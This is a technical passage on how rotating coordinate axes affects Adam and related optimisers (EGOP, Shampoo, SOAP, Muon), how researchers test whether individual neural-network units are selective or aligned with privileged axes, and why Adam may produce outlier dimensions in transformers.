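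### Which properties of the axes matter

Xie and colleagues explain the role of the axes with a simplified Adam that has β₁ = β₂ = 0 and ε = 0. Each step then moves every weight by η against the sign of its slope. Let s be the vector of those signs and H the curvature matrix. On a quadratic loss, one step changes the loss by exactly

−η Σᵢ|gᵢ| + ½η² sᵀHs

The slopes push the loss down, and sᵀHs measures how much the curvature reduces that decrease. It is at most the sum of the absolute values of all entries of H, called the (1,1)-norm. In the valley, this norm is 101 along the original axes. Along the turned axes it is 50.5 + 49.5 + 49.5 + 50.5 = 200, and sᵀHs reaches that value whenever the two slopes have the same sign, as they usually do because both come mainly from the steep direction. A rotation leaves the largest curvature at 100, so theories that use only the largest curvature can't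 distinguish between the two sets of axes.

Xie and colleagues proved convergence bounds for Adam without momentum that depend on a closely related quantity. They tested the norm on a quadratic with 1,000 weights, rotating the axes by increasing amounts and tuning the learning rate each time. As the norm per weight rose from 0.012 to 2.6, Adam's loss after 100 steps rose from 0.00002 to 0.00254. AdaSGD reached 0.00405 whatever the rotation. In theory, Adam should do better than AdaSGD when the norm per weight is below the largest curvature, which was 1 here. Adam with momentum still reached a lower loss than AdaSGD at 2.6, so the norm ranked the rotations correctly but didn't predict where Adam would lose its advantage.

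Maes and colleagues tested several such predictors on GPT-2. They needed a rotation that improves training as well as ones that harm it, so they built one from the singular value decomposition. Every 250 steps, they decomposed the current gradient of each weight matrix as G = USVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and S is zero off its diagonal. They then gave Adam UᵀGV instead of G and rotated its update back. GPT-2 trained faster with this rotation than without it, and the rotation required little extra computation.

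Some theories of Adam assume a limit on the largest entry of the gradient. Global rotations lowered that entry, which should have helped, but training got worse. Another common assumption is that curvature acts mainly within blocks of related weights. The largest entries of the curvature matrix linked weights of the same unit, but the smaller entries outside the blocks were so numerous that together they mattered more. Along Adam's update direction, links to other layers contributed about 15 times as much to the change in a weight's gradient as links to other units in the same layer. The (1,1)-norm correctly ranked the global and singular-value rotations against the ordinary axes, but it did not match the results for output-wise rotations.

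The best predictor of training performance was how evenly an update stretches space. An update matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. Maes and colleagues measured evenness by dividing the standard deviation of these values by their mean, so values of 3 and 1 give 0.5, and equal values give 0. The singular-value rotation produced the most even updates and the global rotation the least even, with the ordinary and output-wise axes in between, and training performance followed the same order.

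The singular-value rotation evens out the update. If β₁ = β₂ = 0, the rotated gradient is UᵀGV = S, and Adam divides each diagonal entry by its size, which gives the identity. Rotating back gives UVᵀ, whose singular values are all 1. The optimiser Muon is designed to produce the same update without storing a rotation. With the values of β₁ and β₂ used in practice, the result is only approximate. Maes and colleagues have no theory of why evening out the update should improve training, and their evidence is a correlation across a few kinds of rotation in one model.

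### Estimating the axes from gradients

The singular-value rotation uses one gradient at a time. DePavia and colleagues instead average over many gradients before training starts, using the expected gradient outer product (EGOP). The method has five steps:

1. Draw M settings of the weights at random, for instance from a standard Gaussian or from the distribution that normally supplies the initial weights.
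2. Compute the gradient gᵢ at each setting and average the outer products, P̂ = (1/M) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ.
3. Find the eigenvectors of P̂ and make them the columns of a rotation V.
4. Store the weights as w = Vφ, start from φ = Vᵀw₀, and train φ with Adam or another adaptive optimiser.
5. At the end, multiply φ by V to recover ordinary weights.

Each eigenvalue is the average squared slope along its eigenvector. In the new coordinates, the averaged matrix's off-diagonal entries are all zero. Adam's v doesn't include those entries, so in these coordinates it leaves out no information from the matrix, at least for gradients like the sampled ones.

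On the turned valley, the method recovers the original axes. The gradient at φ is Hφ, so if the samples have unit variance and centre on the minimum, the average outer product of the gradients is H². Its diagonal entries are 5,000.5 and its off-diagonal entries are 4,999.5. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which are the original w₂ and w₁ axes, with eigenvalues 10,000 and 1. If the samples instead cluster far from the minimum, their gradients point in nearly the same direction, and the average reflects that direction more than the curvature.

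### What the guarantee promises

DePavia and colleagues prove their main guarantee for Adagrad, which divides by the square root of the sum of past squared gradients, and not for Adam. It compares upper bounds on the average excess loss over a run. When the curvature changes slowly enough, the new coordinates multiply the bound by about

(Σᵢ√λᵢ / √λ₁) / (dβ)

where d is the number of weights, the λᵢ are the eigenvalues with λ₁ the largest, and β measures how widely the leading eigenvector spreads over the original axes. To get β, one adds up the absolute values of the eigenvector's entries, squares the sum and divides by d. It is 1/d if the eigenvector lies along one axis and 1 if it spreads evenly over all of them.

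In the valley, the square roots of the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, β is 1 and d is 2, so the factor is 1.01/2 = 0.505, which is also the ratio of the two (1,1)-norms, 101 and 200. The condition number falls from 100 to 1, but the guaranteed gain is only about twofold because the factor can't go below 1/d. In a problem with 1,000 weights, where the square roots add up to ten times the largest and β is 0.6, the factor is 1/60, apart from a constant. If the leading eigenvector lies along an axis, dβ is 1 and no gain is guaranteed.

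The guarantee also assumes a convex loss, exact gradients, and samples that spread equally in all directions and reach as far as the minimum. For non-convex losses, DePavia and colleagues prove a similar result that holds only while training stays near one local minimum. A deep network meets few of these conditions, so the evidence for using the method there is experimental. DePavia and colleagues did find the required eigenvalue decay in small image networks, where a few directions accounted for most of the slope.

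### Cost and results on small problems

A full rotation needs d² numbers. One of the networks in the experiments, which classified pictures of clothing, had 78,400 weights in its first layer, so a full V for that layer would have 6.1 billion entries. DePavia and colleagues reduce this cost by rotating each layer separately and keeping only the r leading eigenvectors, V_r. They then write the layer's weights as

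w = V_r a + (I − V_r V_rᵀ) b

and train both a and b. The vector a gives each leading direction a coordinate of its own, and b handles everything else along the ordinary axes. With r = 50, V_r has 3.9 million entries. Fifty directions were enough to speed up training per pass through the data, and 1,000 or 2,000 gave the fastest progress. The benefit remained even when the number of sampled gradients was only 1% of the number of weights.

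In a three-layer linear network, Adam and Adagrad reached much lower training losses in the new coordinates, even though the experimenters had tuned the learning rates for the original ones. Validation loss improved too. SGD's curves were identical in both sets of coordinates, as expected. The results were similar for a small ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits.

### When rotated data give a different classifier

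A rotation can also change what Adam learns. Rotating every input x to Rx is equivalent to rotating the first layer's weights, because W(Rx) = (WR)x. If the starting weights are rotated to match, gradient descent learns the same classifier with or without the rotation, but Adam generally doesn't. Earlier work found that Adam's decision boundaries bend more to follow the data than gradient descent's, but that work used distributions aligned with the coordinate axes. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) shows that this tendency depends on how the inputs are represented.

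The EGOP method removes Adam's dependence on rotation. Suppose a rotation turns the loss f(w) into f(Rw). The new loss has gradient Rᵀ∇f(Rw) at w, so if the samples have no preferred direction, the average outer product changes from P to RᵀPR and the eigenvectors from V to RᵀV. Storing the weights as w = RᵀVφ gives the loss f(RRᵀVφ) = f(Vφ), which doesn't contain R, so Adam trains on the same problem whatever the rotation. The eigenvectors' signs and order remain arbitrary, but Adam's path doesn't depend on them. In the matrix-recovery experiment above, reordering the axes and flipping their signs changed Adam's weights by less than one part in 10¹⁵ over 40 steps.

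The cancellation is exact only if the eigenvalues are distinct, the initial weights correspond, and the sampled weights either rotate with the problem or there are enough of them to make the average accurate. Invariance guarantees only that every rotation of the data gives the same classifier, which could be a bad one. But according to *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, the method also restores the richer boundaries. The result concerns orthogonal transformations of the data, so it doesn't cover stretching the inputs.

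### Shampoo and SOAP as moving rotations

The EGOP method normally fixes its rotation before training. Shampoo, which Gupta, Koren and Singer introduced in 2018, and SOAP, which Vyas and colleagues introduced in 2024, recompute theirs as training proceeds. For a weight matrix with gradient G, both keep running statistics of the form

C_out = average of GGᵀ and C_in = average of GᵀG

Let U hold the eigenvectors of C_out, with eigenvalues λᵢ, and V those of C_in, with eigenvalues μⱼ. Shampoo's basic update is

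W → W − η C_out^(−1/4) G C_in^(−1/4)

Writing both matrices in terms of their eigenvectors shows that this is a rotation in disguise. Shampoo computes G̃ = UᵀGV, divides entry (i, j) by (λᵢμⱼ)^(1/4), and rotates the result back. SOAP uses the same rotation but runs Adam on G̃:

W → W − η U [m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)] Vᵀ

Here m̂ and v̂ are Adam's usual averages, expressed in the rotated coordinates. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, Shampoo derives a million scales from 2,000 eigenvalues, while SOAP measures each scale separately. If the averages that determine U and V contained only the current gradient, U and V would be the rotations in that gradient's singular value decomposition, as in the GPT-2 experiment by Maes and colleagues. Averaging over many batches makes the axes less sensitive to noise.

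These methods also adapt to rotated data. Rotating the inputs by R changes G to GRᵀ and V to RV, so G̃ = UᵀGRᵀRV = UᵀGV, the same as before.

For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, SOAP stores four million numbers for its two statistics and two rotations, on top of the million weights and Adam's two million averages. A full EGOP rotation would need 10¹² numbers. Each step of SOAP takes about eight products of 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, or 8 billion multiplications, to rotate the gradient and its average, rotate the update back and collect the statistics. Processing a batch of 100,000 tokens forwards and backwards through that layer takes about 300 billion multiplications, so SOAP adds roughly 3%. With a batch of 1,000 tokens, it would more than triple the work. Finding eigenvectors takes more computation than any of these products, so Vyas and colleagues suggest doing it only every 10 to 100 batches.

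SOAP and Shampoo save memory by restricting how they rotate the layer's weights: U mixes whole rows of the gradient and V mixes whole columns. Suppose a 2 by 2 gradient has four independent entries with mean zero and variances 1 and 99 in the top row, and 99 and 1 in the bottom row. Every row and column has a total variance of 100, so C_out and C_in are both 100 times the identity, and neither determines which axes to use. Rotating the rows by 45 degrees gives all four entries a variance of 50, so Adam would scale them about equally. The full 4 by 4 average of outer products is diagonal with entries 1, 99, 99 and 1, so it still separates the two scales.

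DePavia and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction on a regression problem in which the weights are multiplied by random numbers. When these numbers all equal 1, the curvature splits exactly into a row part and a column part, which suits Shampoo and SOAP. As the numbers became more varied, both methods slowed down, while Adam with an EGOP rotation kept its speed. Once the standard deviation reached 0.5, neither Shampoo nor SOAP beat Adam with EGOP, even with a new rotation at every step. The restriction can't fully explain EGOP's advantage, because the EGOP rotation also worked better on a matrix-factorisation problem where the curvature within each factor splits exactly.

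### Comparisons on larger networks

In their largest test, DePavia and colleagues trained a deep residual network on ImageNet. The table gives the median number of passes through the data and the hours needed to bring the validation loss below 1.3. The hours include the time spent estimating the EGOP rotation.

| Method | Rotation computed | Epochs | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Never | 24 | 5.66 |
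| AdamW with EGOP | Once, before training | 15 | 4.14 |
| AdamW with EGOP | Every epoch | 13 | 3.62 |
| SOAP | Once | 20 | 7.06 |
| SOAP | Every 100 batches | 13 | 4.82 |
| SOAP | Every 10,000 batches, about once an epoch | 14 | 4.63 |

Refreshing the EGOP rotation every epoch cut training time by 36% compared with ordinary AdamW. It was also faster than SOAP, almost entirely because each epoch took less time. But training time depends heavily on how well the code is written, and the people who ran this comparison had designed one of the methods. The number of epochs is a fairer guide to the quality of the axes, and the best versions of EGOP and SOAP both needed 13.

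Random rotations barely harmed ResNet-50 in the study by Maes and colleagues, but a carefully chosen rotation helped a similar network a great deal. If random rotations do an architecture no harm, its ordinary axes may be no better than random ones, and a good rotation may still help it a great deal.

ImageNet results don't show how these methods compare on language models. DePavia and colleagues cite the original SOAP experiments, in which SOAP beat both Adam and Shampoo at language-model pretraining, but they didn't test their own method on language models. Gong and colleagues reported savings for *ARO* on language models, but those savings are a different measure from the ImageNet hours, so we can't use the two results to rank the methods.

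*ARO* is also useful as a general description of this family. An optimiser in the family rotates the gradient, applies some base rule N, and rotates the result back, which for rotations on both sides gives

W → W − η U N(UᵀGV) Vᵀ

Shampoo and SOAP fit this form with different choices of N, and setting V = I rotates only the rows. Most of the methods above choose their axes from the eigenvectors or singular vectors of gradients, regardless of N, but Gong and colleagues take N into account when they choose the rotation.

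As mentioned earlier, they found it unstable to pick the rotation that makes the loss fall fastest, though this is the obvious choice. The valley illustrates one possible reason. If N takes signs, the loss initially falls at a rate of η times the sum of the absolute slopes. At (1, 1) that sum is 101 along the original axes and 141 along the turned ones, so this method would choose the turned axes. But, as shown earlier, a sign step along those axes changes only w₂. The curvature term is also about twice as large, 200 instead of 101, so the step overshoots at a smaller learning rate. The rotation that reduces the loss fastest at first can therefore mix the curvatures instead of separating them.

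### Stale axes

A network's curvature changes during training, so a rotation that was right at one point becomes wrong later. The damage depends on the angle between the stored axes and the valley's true axes. The table gives the condition number that remains after scaling each coordinate by its own curvature.

| Error in the axes | Remaining condition number |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 1° | 1.4 |
| 5° | 4.7 |
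| 10° | 13 |
| 45° | 100 |

An error of a few degrees in the rotation loses part of the gain. Smaller errors matter as the curvatures become more unequal, because even a small share of the steep direction can dominate a flat coordinate. In the ImageNet comparison, SOAP took 20 epochs with a single rotation and 13 with regular refreshes. The single EGOP rotation took 15 epochs, fewer than SOAP's single rotation, perhaps because it averaged over many settings of the weights. In the GPT-2 experiment by Maes and colleagues, the updates became more even immediately after each refresh, then less even as the rotation became older.

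Reusing old matrices is riskier for Shampoo than for SOAP. SOAP updates v at every step, so with an old rotation it still runs Adam, but along less suitable axes. When Shampoo reuses old inverse roots, its step sizes are out of date too. Frans and colleagues found that a simple version of Shampoo diverged for this reason.

### Near-equal eigenvalues and old averages

Near-equal eigenvalues make these axes unstable, as they did for principal-component whitening. This does limited harm to the scaling in a full EGOP rotation, because the two directions and every direction between them have nearly the same average squared slope. It can do more harm in SOAP, where two rows with the same total can have very different entries, as in the 2 by 2 example. Mixing those rows removes differences that Adam could have used.

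Each refresh also leaves Adam's averages in the old coordinates. The average gradient m is easy to convert by replacing it with U₁ᵀU₀ m V₀ᵀV₁, where U₀ and V₀ are the old rotations and U₁ and V₁ are the new ones. SOAP gets the same result by keeping m in the ordinary coordinates and rotating it at each step. Skipping the conversion can reverse the direction of a step, because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary and recomputing the eigenvector may flip it. The stored entry of m then moves the weights in a direction that increases the loss until new gradients outweigh it.

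As explained earlier, v can't be converted exactly. Suppose two coordinates have typical gradients of 1 and 100, so that their entries of v are 1 and 10,000, and a refresh swaps the axes without swapping these entries. Even if m is correct, the next step along the steep direction is about 30 times too large with β₂ = 0.999, and 4.5 times too large with β₂ = 0.95. Matching each new eigenvector to the old one it most resembles, and moving the entries of v accordingly, prevents this error when the axes have only changed places, but doesn't help when they have mixed.

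The GPT-2 experiment did not convert Adam's running averages, m and v, to the new axes when the singular-value rotation changed, and training still improved. This was fairly safe because the rotation changed only every 250 steps, while with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, m loses nine tenths of its old content within 22 steps and v within 45. With Adam's default β₂ of 0.999, v would take about 2,300 steps to lose as much, so it would always mix values measured along several old sets of axes. Lowering β₂ or changing the rotation less often reduces this problem, but changing the rotation less often also leaves the axes more out of date.

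## Measuring whether single units are selective

A rotation that makes Adam faster may leave every unit as hard to interpret as before, so selectivity has to be measured separately. It is easily confused with two other properties, neither of which means that a layer has a selective unit. One is having an outlier dimension, a coordinate whose values are far larger than the rest. The other is having axes that differ statistically from random directions, which is the sign of a privileged basis.

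### Large values, special axes and selective units

Layers with two units are enough to show that each of these properties can occur without the other two. Suppose a layer produces nearly the same vector, of length 100, for every input, and training sets the vector's direction at random. If the direction is 3 degrees from the first axis, the vector is (99.9, 5.2) and the first coordinate is an outlier. In about one training run in eight, one coordinate will be at least ten times the other. But across runs no direction is more common than any other, and a unit that gives about 99.9 on every input isn't selective. Outliers like this arise by chance only in narrow layers. In a layer with 1,000 units, a vector of the same length in a random direction has coordinates of about 3 each, so a coordinate near 100 would be good evidence that the axes are special.

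Suppose the words "horse", "Tuesday", "copper" and "seven" give the vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Every value along the axes is 1 or −1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes these values to 0, 1.41 and −1.41, so the original axes are distinctive. But the two coordinates of each vector are equal in magnitude, and neither unit is selective. The first unit is positive for "horse" and "Tuesday", and the second is positive for "horse" and "copper".

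A third layer encodes wind direction as (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is measured from east and all directions are equally common. Its first unit exceeds 0.9 only when the wind is within 26 degrees of east, or for about one input in seven. If we count values above 0.9 as a response, this unit is a selective detector of easterly winds. If we rotated the layer's axes by 45 degrees, the unit would detect north-easterly winds equally well, so neither of the original axes is unusually selective compared with other axes.

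### The kurtosis test

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, proposed a test for a privileged basis that needs no threshold. It takes the activation vector h for one token, treats its d coordinates as d samples from a distribution, and computes their kurtosis:

K = (1/d) Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)⁴ / [(1/d) Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)²]²

Here h̄ is the mean of the coordinates. The fourth power gives large coordinates most of the weight. K is 1 if half the coordinates are 1 and half are −1, and about 1,000 if only one coordinate out of 1,000 is nonzero. The final figure is the average of K over many tokens.

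If nothing distinguishes the axes, each feature should have a random direction. We can draw one by taking d independent numbers from a standard Gaussian and dividing them by the length of the resulting vector, because the joint distribution of those numbers is the same in every direction. The division doesn't affect K, since it scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor. For large d, K is therefore close to E[z⁴]/E[z²]², where z is a standard Gaussian variable. Integration by parts gives E[z f(z)] = E[f′(z)], and setting f(z) = z³ gives E[z⁴] = 3E[z²] = 3. Since E[z²] = 1, K is about 3.

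A real activation vector is a sum of many features, h = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + …, with strengths aₖ and random directions rₖ. Each coordinate of h is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, which is also Gaussian, so K is again about 3.

The exact average of K for a random direction is 3(d − 1)/(d + 1). This is 2.45 for 10 units and 2.995 for 1,280, the width of the transformer that Elhage and colleagues tested. At that width, K for a single vector has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a reading of 3.1 is consistent with a random direction. Averaging over tokens reduces this error only if their vectors differ. If all tokens share one large component, the error is nearly the same for each token.

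Random rotation also provides a check on the test. It turns any vector into a random direction, so K should be 3 for rotated activations whatever the network has learned. In the transformer, K was far higher than 3 before a fixed random rotation and almost exactly 3 after it.

We can also translate K into a number of coordinates. For a vector v of length one, *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) computes 1/Σvᵢ⁴, which equals k if the vector is spread evenly over k coordinates. When the coordinates average zero, K is d divided by this count. A kurtosis of 300 in a layer of 1,200 units therefore means the vector is as concentrated as one spread evenly over four units.

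### What kurtosis leaves open

A high K shows that the axes differ from random directions, but not that any unit is selective. Suppose 999 coordinates are standard Gaussian and one more equals 50 on every input. K is then about 510, although the constant coordinate carries no information about the input. Without that coordinate, K falls to 3.

A kurtosis K of 3 doesn't show that the axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that K would also be 3 if feature strengths were Gaussian. For example, if each of 1,000 units carried one feature with Gaussian strength, every feature would be aligned with an axis and K would still be 3. They consider Gaussian strengths unlikely because many features seem to be absent from most inputs.

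One can instead compute the kurtosis of a single unit's activation over many inputs, which is high if the unit responds rarely but strongly. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used kurtosis to describe units that recur across training runs. They compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. For each hidden feed-forward unit in one model, they found the most correlated unit in each of the others over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted from each of these correlations the highest one they found after mixing the other model's units with a random matrix.

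In the medium-sized model, this excess correlation was above 0.5 for 1,253 of 98,304 units. Those units usually had a clear interpretation and a very high kurtosis over tokens, while the others typically had a kurtosis of about 3. But a unit that responds to one input in a thousand has a kurtosis of about 1,000 whether or not those inputs have anything in common. Researchers can therefore use high kurtosis to find candidate selective units, but they still have to look at what those units respond to.

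### Counting interpretable units at each angle

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested whether the axes of an image network are more interpretable than other directions. Earlier work had found no difference between single units and random combinations of units. Their method uses a collection of images in which people have labelled the regions that show each of 1,197 concepts, such as objects, textures and colours. It scores a layer as follows:

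1. For each unit, find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations.
2. Mark the regions of every image where the unit exceeds that level.
3. For each concept, divide the area that the marked and labelled regions share by the total area that they cover together. If a unit marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 60 and the two overlap on 20, the score is 20/140, or 0.14.
4. Count the unit as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04.
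5. Count how many different concepts have a detector.

They applied this to 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, after training it to recognise scenes. They then gradually applied a random rotation Q. A rotation turns vectors by some angle in each of a set of separate planes, and Qᵅ turns them by a fraction α of each angle. The number of detected concepts fell as α rose from 0 to 1, ending 80% lower. The rotation removed no information, because the next layer could undo it. AlexNet's axes were therefore special in a way that the wind-direction layer's axes are not.

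The threshold of 0.04 is lenient, though the ranking of networks stayed the same at other thresholds. Among units that people could interpret, human raters accepted 71% of the method's labels for this layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. The method also misses any concept that the image labels don't include.

Random directions are an easy baseline to beat. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) added an upper limit by searching for the best rotation of the residual stream in 12 language models. The targets were units of another model and linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. For each target, the study found the most correlated coordinate on some inputs and measured the correlation on others. Between models, the correlation averaged 0.27 along the ordinary axes and 0.25 after a random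 rotation. This difference was small, but the ordinary axes did better in all 12 pairs. The best rotation found beat the ordinary axes for every model and every target, usually by a wide margin. The ordinary axes therefore contain some information that random ones don't, but most of the relevant structure isn't aligned with them.

### Matching units between networks

If the axes are special, independent training runs may produce similar units, and one can test this without a list of concepts. One method pairs each unit with the most correlated unit in the other network. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) shows how this can mislead. Suppose networks X and Y have three units each, with no unit in X correlated with any in Y, and network Z has six units that copy all of them. Every unit in X and Y has a perfect match in Z, so X and Y both score 1 against Z but 0 against each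 other. This method therefore tends to rate wide networks as similar to any other network.

Their soft matching distance avoids this by making every unit count. Let xᵢ be the list of unit i's responses to all the inputs in one network, and yⱼ the same for unit j in the other. The distance d is given by

d² = min over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²

Each entry Pᵢⱼ is a non-negative weight measuring how strongly unit i in the first network is paired with unit j in the second. The weights for each of the Nₓ units in the first network must add up to 1/Nₓ, and those for each of the N_y units in the second to 1/N_y. For networks of equal size, the best P is a one-to-one matching. Replacing the squared distances with correlations and maximising gives a similarity score, which is 0.5 for X and Z. Flipping a unit's sign lowers this score, so comparisons of residual streams, where signs are arbitrary, should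 use absolute correlations.

Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one of two image classifiers and found that the score fell as the angle grew. This happened with different seeds, architectures and training images, so the networks had developed partly similar units.

Researchers know the true features of synthetic data, so they can match units to them directly. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) generates data from five variables, matches each variable to one unit and averages the correlations between the matched pairs. It separately reports how well a linear combination of units predicts each variable, a measure that rotating the units wouldn't change. Both measures were above 0.99 in the main configuration. In one variant the linear fit stayed high, but the units could take much longer to line up with the variables, depending on the initial weights.

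The average correlation after matching is hard to interpret without a rotation baseline. Suppose two units match two independent variables perfectly. After we rotate the units by a random angle, the score is still 0.90 on average and at least 0.71, so a score of 0.9 in such a small layer is not evidence that the units align with the variables.

### The Spotlight Resonance Method

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, measures whether activation vectors cluster around given axes. The method takes two of the axes and turns a direction s(θ), the spotlight, through a full circle in the plane that contains both. At each angle θ it calculates

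f(θ) = the fraction of activation vectors h for which h·s(θ)/‖h‖ ≥ ε

With ε = 0.9, the method measures the fraction of vectors within 26 degrees of the spotlight. It repeats this for every pair of axes. If the fraction peaks where the spotlight crosses an axis, vectors cluster around that axis.

Bird trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, using activation functions that act along axes other than the ordinary ones. After training, peaks appeared along the activation function's axes. There were no peaks along random axes and only one small peak along the ordinary ones. The Adam optimiser can't explain this result, because Bird used gradient descent with momentum.

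These peaks are strong evidence of clustering. In a layer with 24 units, a random vector falls within 26 degrees of a given direction less than once in a billion draws. But the narrow spotlight misses weaker alignment, such as a vector with half its squared length along one axis, which is 45 degrees from that axis. Clustering doesn't establish selectivity, so Bird also examined a few hand-picked units class by class. Some seemed to respond to sky and water, to vehicles or to eyes, but Bird describes this evidence as preliminary.

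### Axes that matter but differ between runs

A network can depend on its axes even if another training run would produce different ones. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested dependence and agreement between training runs separately. To test dependence, they took a small image classifier with 92% accuracy, rotated a layer's values just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. Accuracy fell substantially, so the later layers couldn't undo the rotation. Doing this to successive layers did about as much damage as leaving those layers at random weights. This doesn't show that a network trained in the rotated coordinates from the start would do badly, since its early layers could adapt too.

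One study tested agreement between independently trained ResNet-20 image classifiers by matching their units one to one and measuring how strongly the paired units varied together. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed the result. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

This seems to conflict with the soft-matching results, which also included ResNet-20, but the baselines differ. Khosla and Williams compared trained networks with rotated copies, while Brown and colleagues compared them with untrained networks. Training can make units less alike than at initialisation but still more alike than after a random rotation. The results are evidence against the idea that every run converges to the same axes, but not against privileged axes.

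Copying the first two blocks of one network into another and freezing them made the two networks' later units match significantly better, in both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) consider two ReLU networks where, at each of two adjacent layers, a linear map plus a shift turns one network's values into the other's. They prove that the units in the earlier layer must correspond one to one, apart from scale, if each ReLU switches on and off across the inputs and the next layer uses its output. The proof relies on ReLU's kink at zero, which a linear map can't remove. Real networks satisfy these conditions only approximately, and the theorem doesn't cover the residual stream, which has no elementwise nonlinearity.

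### A protocol for judging a reparameterisation

Suppose someone claims that training in new coordinates makes units more selective. After checking that both versions start with the same function, one can test the claim in five steps:

1. **Compare at equal loss.** Tune the learning rate for each version and measure both when they reach the same validation loss. In the Pythia language models, de Varda and colleagues found that the advantage of ordinary axes over random ones grew from about 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end. A version that has learned more may therefore have more strongly aligned axes for that reason alone.
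2. **Use several seeds.** Treat each pair of runs as one observation, because units in the same network aren't independent. If all the pairs differ in the same direction, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.06 for five pairs and 0.03 for six.
3. **Add random rotations.** Score the trained activations along the ordinary axes and after at least ten random rotations, and report the difference. Choose each unit's label or partner on one set of inputs and score it on another. Also train a version with a random rotation in place of the proposed one, to see whether the particular choice matters.
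4. **Repeat with a rotation-equivariant optimiser.** Under SGD or AdaSGD, a rotation that is a symmetry of the network leaves the two versions equivalent throughout training. Any difference in their scores then comes only from measuring along different axes. An effect on training has to show up as an additional difference under Adam.
5. **Report outlier dimensions separately.** Give their number, and give every score with and without them.

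Muon also meets the condition in step 4 for rotations of the rows and columns of each weight matrix, but it may affect kurtosis in another way. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) argues that updates like Muon's keep weight matrices closer to rotations, which makes activations more Gaussian in networks without skip connections. SGD or AdaSGD is therefore a cleaner control.

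Elhage and colleagues counted any value above 6 in absolute size as an outlier, a threshold that suited their models. But reciprocal rescaling can push values in a hidden layer above a fixed threshold without changing the function, so it is safer to set the threshold as a multiple of the layer's typical value. Unusual tokens can also distort the scores. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence, and final punctuation or special tokens, because in most models their activations were orders of magnitude larger than the rest and inflated the results.

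## How Adam aligns activations with coordinate axes

Rotating the residual stream doesn't change a transformer's function, so there is no obvious reason for a large vector in the stream to lie along a single coordinate. Yet Tim Dettmers found that in large trained transformers, some coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues investigated why such large values line up with the axes.

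Recent models still have these outlier dimensions. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, so that a Gaussian scores 0) of the vectors that enter the query, key and value matrices. In Llama-3.2-3B, even with the first token left out, it is 24.4 along the ordinary axes and −0.02 after a rotation. Rounding these vectors to 4 bits produces an error of 21.5% of their squared length before the rotation and 2.4% after it. Much of the research on outliers therefore comes from people who want to compress models.

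### Ruling out LayerNorm and rounding

Elhage and colleagues worked with a 200-million-parameter transformer. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a test batch of 128 texts.

They first suspected LayerNorm, because its mean subtraction and per-coordinate gains depend on the axes. They replaced it with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and has one gain for all coordinates. The model trained just as well, and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails.

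Rounding might also explain the alignment. Computers lose small contributions when they add them to large numbers, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the trained weights, which the new normalisation let them do without changing the function, apart from rounding. The loss rose slightly on average, but by much less than it varied between training runs with different random seeds, so the trained network didn't need its particular axes to make good predictions.

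Rounding could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. One applied the same rotation whenever a block read from the stream, and its transpose whenever a block wrote to the stream. The other used a different rotation for every read and write. Both trained as well as the original and had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the stream. But in the shared-rotation model, the vectors the blocks received after the rotation had tails as heavy as the original's.

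A short calculation explains this. Let s be the stream and R the shared rotation. A block reads x = Rs and adds RᵀWh to the stream, where W is its output matrix and h its hidden vector. The vector x therefore changes as follows:

x → R(s + RᵀWh) = x + Wh

This is exactly how the stream of an ordinary transformer changes. If both models start from the same weights, x matches the ordinary stream, and Adam receives the same gradients and takes the same steps, apart from rounding. The outliers therefore appear in x, whose coordinates are those of the stored weights. The stream s = Rᵀx is a randomly rotated copy of x, so each outlier is spread over all of its coordinates.

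The shared-rotation model is therefore a test of whether rounding in the stream causes the outliers. The computer adds the blocks' outputs in the coordinates of s, so if rounding in those sums were the cause, the outliers should have appeared in those coordinates.

When each matrix is rotated independently, it has its own coordinates for the residual stream, so the axes Adam aligns activations with in one layer are unrelated to those in the next. Elhage and colleagues found only slightly heavy tails in the vectors entering the feed-forward blocks, mostly in early layers. They concluded that a single layer has a small effect and that large outliers arise only when many layers share the same coordinates.

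By elimination, Adam was the strongest remaining candidate among the operations that depend on the coordinate axes. Elhage and colleagues attributed the alignment to it only provisionally, because they could have missed another mechanism.

### Replacing Adam with SGD

With Gaussian initial weights and a single normalisation gain, a rotated starting network is as likely as the original. SGD keeps them equally likely, so no axis of the residual stream can be special on average after training. This argument fails for Adam, but its failure doesn't show that Adam must produce outliers.

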